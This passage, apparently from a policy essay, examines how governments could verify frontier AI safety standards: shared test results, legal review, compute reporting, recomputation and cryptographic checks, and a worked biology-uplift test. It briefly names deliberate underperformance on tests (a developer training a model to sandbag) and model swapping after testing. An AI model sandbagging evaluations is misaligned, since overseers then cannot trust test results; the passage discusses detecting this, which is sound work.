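Governments could agree to accept each other's test results, so that each developer dealt mainly with the institute in its home state. OECD members have had such an agreement for chemicals since 1981. They must accept safety data from each other's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed test methods and quality rules. A French regulator that doubts an American result can buy the same chemical and repeat the test, but it could not check tests of an American AI model this way because the unfiltered version is not for sale.

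Other governments would therefore have to trust the home state's institute more than chemical regulators have to trust each other. If Britain had relied on American tests of Mythos 5.1, it would have depended on an institute with about a sixth of the budget of its own AISI. China would have trouble joining such an arrangement because, as Lee and Hedlin point out, it has no specialised central institute for AI safety.

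Fort's 2024 paper on the institutes suggests that like-minded countries are best placed to agree on safety thresholds, because thresholds reflect how much risk each country will accept. Fort expects cooperation between the United States and China to suit less contentious standards, such as plans for responding to incidents. Mutual recognition of pass or fail verdicts would probably have to start among allies too.

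#### Assessing laws

Trager's plan would assess states' published laws instead of their developers' models. California's law on advanced AI, for example, gives public bodies a role in verifying companies' claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

A duty can also have little force. Under China's latest safety framework, developers should validate a model's safety during training, but the framework is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no right of access, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Vague terms can cause problems even in a binding law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the United States still had no settled definition of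 a reportable incident.

Reading a law does not show whether developers obey it. FATF's record is discouraging, since many countries passed better laws against money laundering without clearly reducing it. In AI, the research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The other five may have run tests without reporting the results, but a reviewer could not tell that from the law.

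#### Reports from computing providers

Companies that rent out computing power could report customers who use enough of it to train a powerful model. Some treaty proposals rely on this kind of information. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training.

The number of customers a provider would report depends on the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100. One chip would reach 10²¹ in 29 days, so at the lowest threshold providers would have to report someone who rented a single chip for a month. A thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in the same time but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵.

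These reports could reveal that a developer had trained a large model without telling anyone, but not whether the model could help make a pathogen. Several of the largest developers also own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

A hidden data centre would not report. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a facility with the power of 10,000 H100 chips, and does not establish the smallest facility they could detect. A facility half that size could reach even the highest threshold in about two months. Reliable methods for counting a model's training calculations still need research, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

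#### Low-disclosure verification

Arms inspectors have long needed to confirm one fact without learning others. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could use a neutron detector to tell types of missile apart without opening the canisters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this detector and warns that there is not yet a comparable way to measure the harm an AI system might do.

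Cryptography could help answer narrower questions. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, a developer can run an agreed program on private data and prove that it ran correctly, showing the other side only the result. But such proofs take too much computing power to use on the training of a large model.

Recomputation is more practical. A device on a data centre's network records what goes in and out, and a trusted computer repeats a random sample of the work. If 5 per cent of the recorded jobs were not what the operator declared, a check of 100 jobs would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of missing them all (0.95¹⁰⁰). The check cannot catch work that never passes through the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for a recording device that both sides could trust.

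The Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, published a study of these methods on 24 November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

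After a safety test, it would be useful to verify that the model in a company's data centre is the one an institute tested. An inspector could examine the company's records, the company could supply a cryptographic proof, or a device on the network could sample the model's answers. Any of these methods could reveal that the company had swapped in a different model, but they would not show whether the original test was any good.

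Shih and colleagues conclude that the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes early trials by two companies. Amodo is piloting recomputation on Nvidia H200 chips, and Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its checks at a test site. The team will publish its failures and successes, but Amodo gives no results from either trial.

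Estimates of when such tools will be ready differ. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) concludes that states need significant research progress before they can verify such rules with confidence. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged the tools not ready to deploy.

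Better verification technology would not settle who should build it. Chinese officials distrust Western verification tools, partly because American lawmakers proposed in 2025 to track AI chips and disable them remotely, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). A device that can confirm more may also reveal more about the work it monitors.

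### A dangerous-biology test under three kinds of access

Suppose a standard requires a model to fail a dangerous-biology test before release. Testers ask two groups of beginners to perform a harmless stand-in for a key step in making a pathogen. One group can use the model and the other only a search engine. If the model does not double the beginners' success rate, it fails the test and the developer may release it.

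#### Public access only

Outsiders cannot run the test before release because the public has no access to the model. They have to trust the developer to run it properly and report the result honestly.

After release, a laboratory could repeat the test with the public chatbot. If the group using it did twice as well, that would be good evidence that the developer had broken the standard. If the group did no better, the model's safeguards might only have hidden the danger. With an open-weight model, the laboratory could remove the safeguards and get a clearer answer, but by then nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

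#### A national institute

The developer now gives an institute a version without safeguards, and the institute runs the test before release. Instead of relying on the developer's own result, the public has to trust the institute's skill and independence, and trust the developer to release the same model it handed over. Foreign governments must also trust the home state not to stop the test or suppress the result.

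The testing institute also needs enough time. The Institute for Security and Technology examined an American proposal that would require tests before release but would not let the government's testers block a model. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release it anyway. Recruiting and supervising hundreds of beginners can take months, so a model could reach the public before the testing institute knew whether the model had failed.

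#### An accredited auditor

An auditor could work at the developer's offices, use the unfiltered model and read the training records for signs that the developer had trained the model to underperform. The auditor would publish only whether the model had failed the test. The developer would keep its secrets, and the home state would have less reason to object if the auditor and its staff were local.

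The public would have to trust the developer to show the auditor complete records, the auditor not to go easy on a client, and the accrediting body to punish the auditor if it did. Publishing the number of participants and both groups' success rates would let outsiders see whether the result was close, while revealing little about how the model works.

### Whether access is the main obstacle

Even a tester with full access might not be able to say whether the model had failed. Suppose each group has 100 beginners, and 10 succeed without the model and 20 with it. The success rate has doubled, but the standard error of the difference is

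√(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. Access to the weights would not narrow that range. Four times as many beginners would halve it.

Cheaper tests have a different weakness. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model is probably safe in that respect if it fails a test of dangerous knowledge, but may not be dangerous if it passes. Answering questions about biology is easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

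Jake Taylor, who set up the American testing institute and now runs an AI company, wants safety tests that are public and standardised. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. Public tests would let outsiders criticise the method, though developers could also train their models on the questions.

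Disagreement about the limit comes even earlier, because no experiment can settle whether doubling a beginner's chances is unacceptable. The proposed computing thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. The EU has already partly separated the question of limits from that of access. The Commission can demand access to models on the EU market, but the code of practice still lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The comparison is imperfect because the experts finished the code a year before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on these developers.

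These points are strong evidence against the idea that restricted access explains why AI standards contain so few limits. But poor access also makes the other two problems worse. Test science improves more slowly when most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have. Governments are also less willing to accept a limit if they cannot tell whether a rival is obeying it. In September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposed an AI agreement with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

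The nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 show how restricted access can limit what an agreement covers. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The governments did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

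An AI standard could have a similar gap if governments agreed on rules for published safety plans and released chatbots, which outsiders can check, but left out unreleased models. For now, immature tests and disagreement about limits are bigger obstacles than access, because testers have almost no agreed limits to enforce. If governments did agree on a limit, they would need access to each new model before its release, and the developer's home state could withdraw that access each time.
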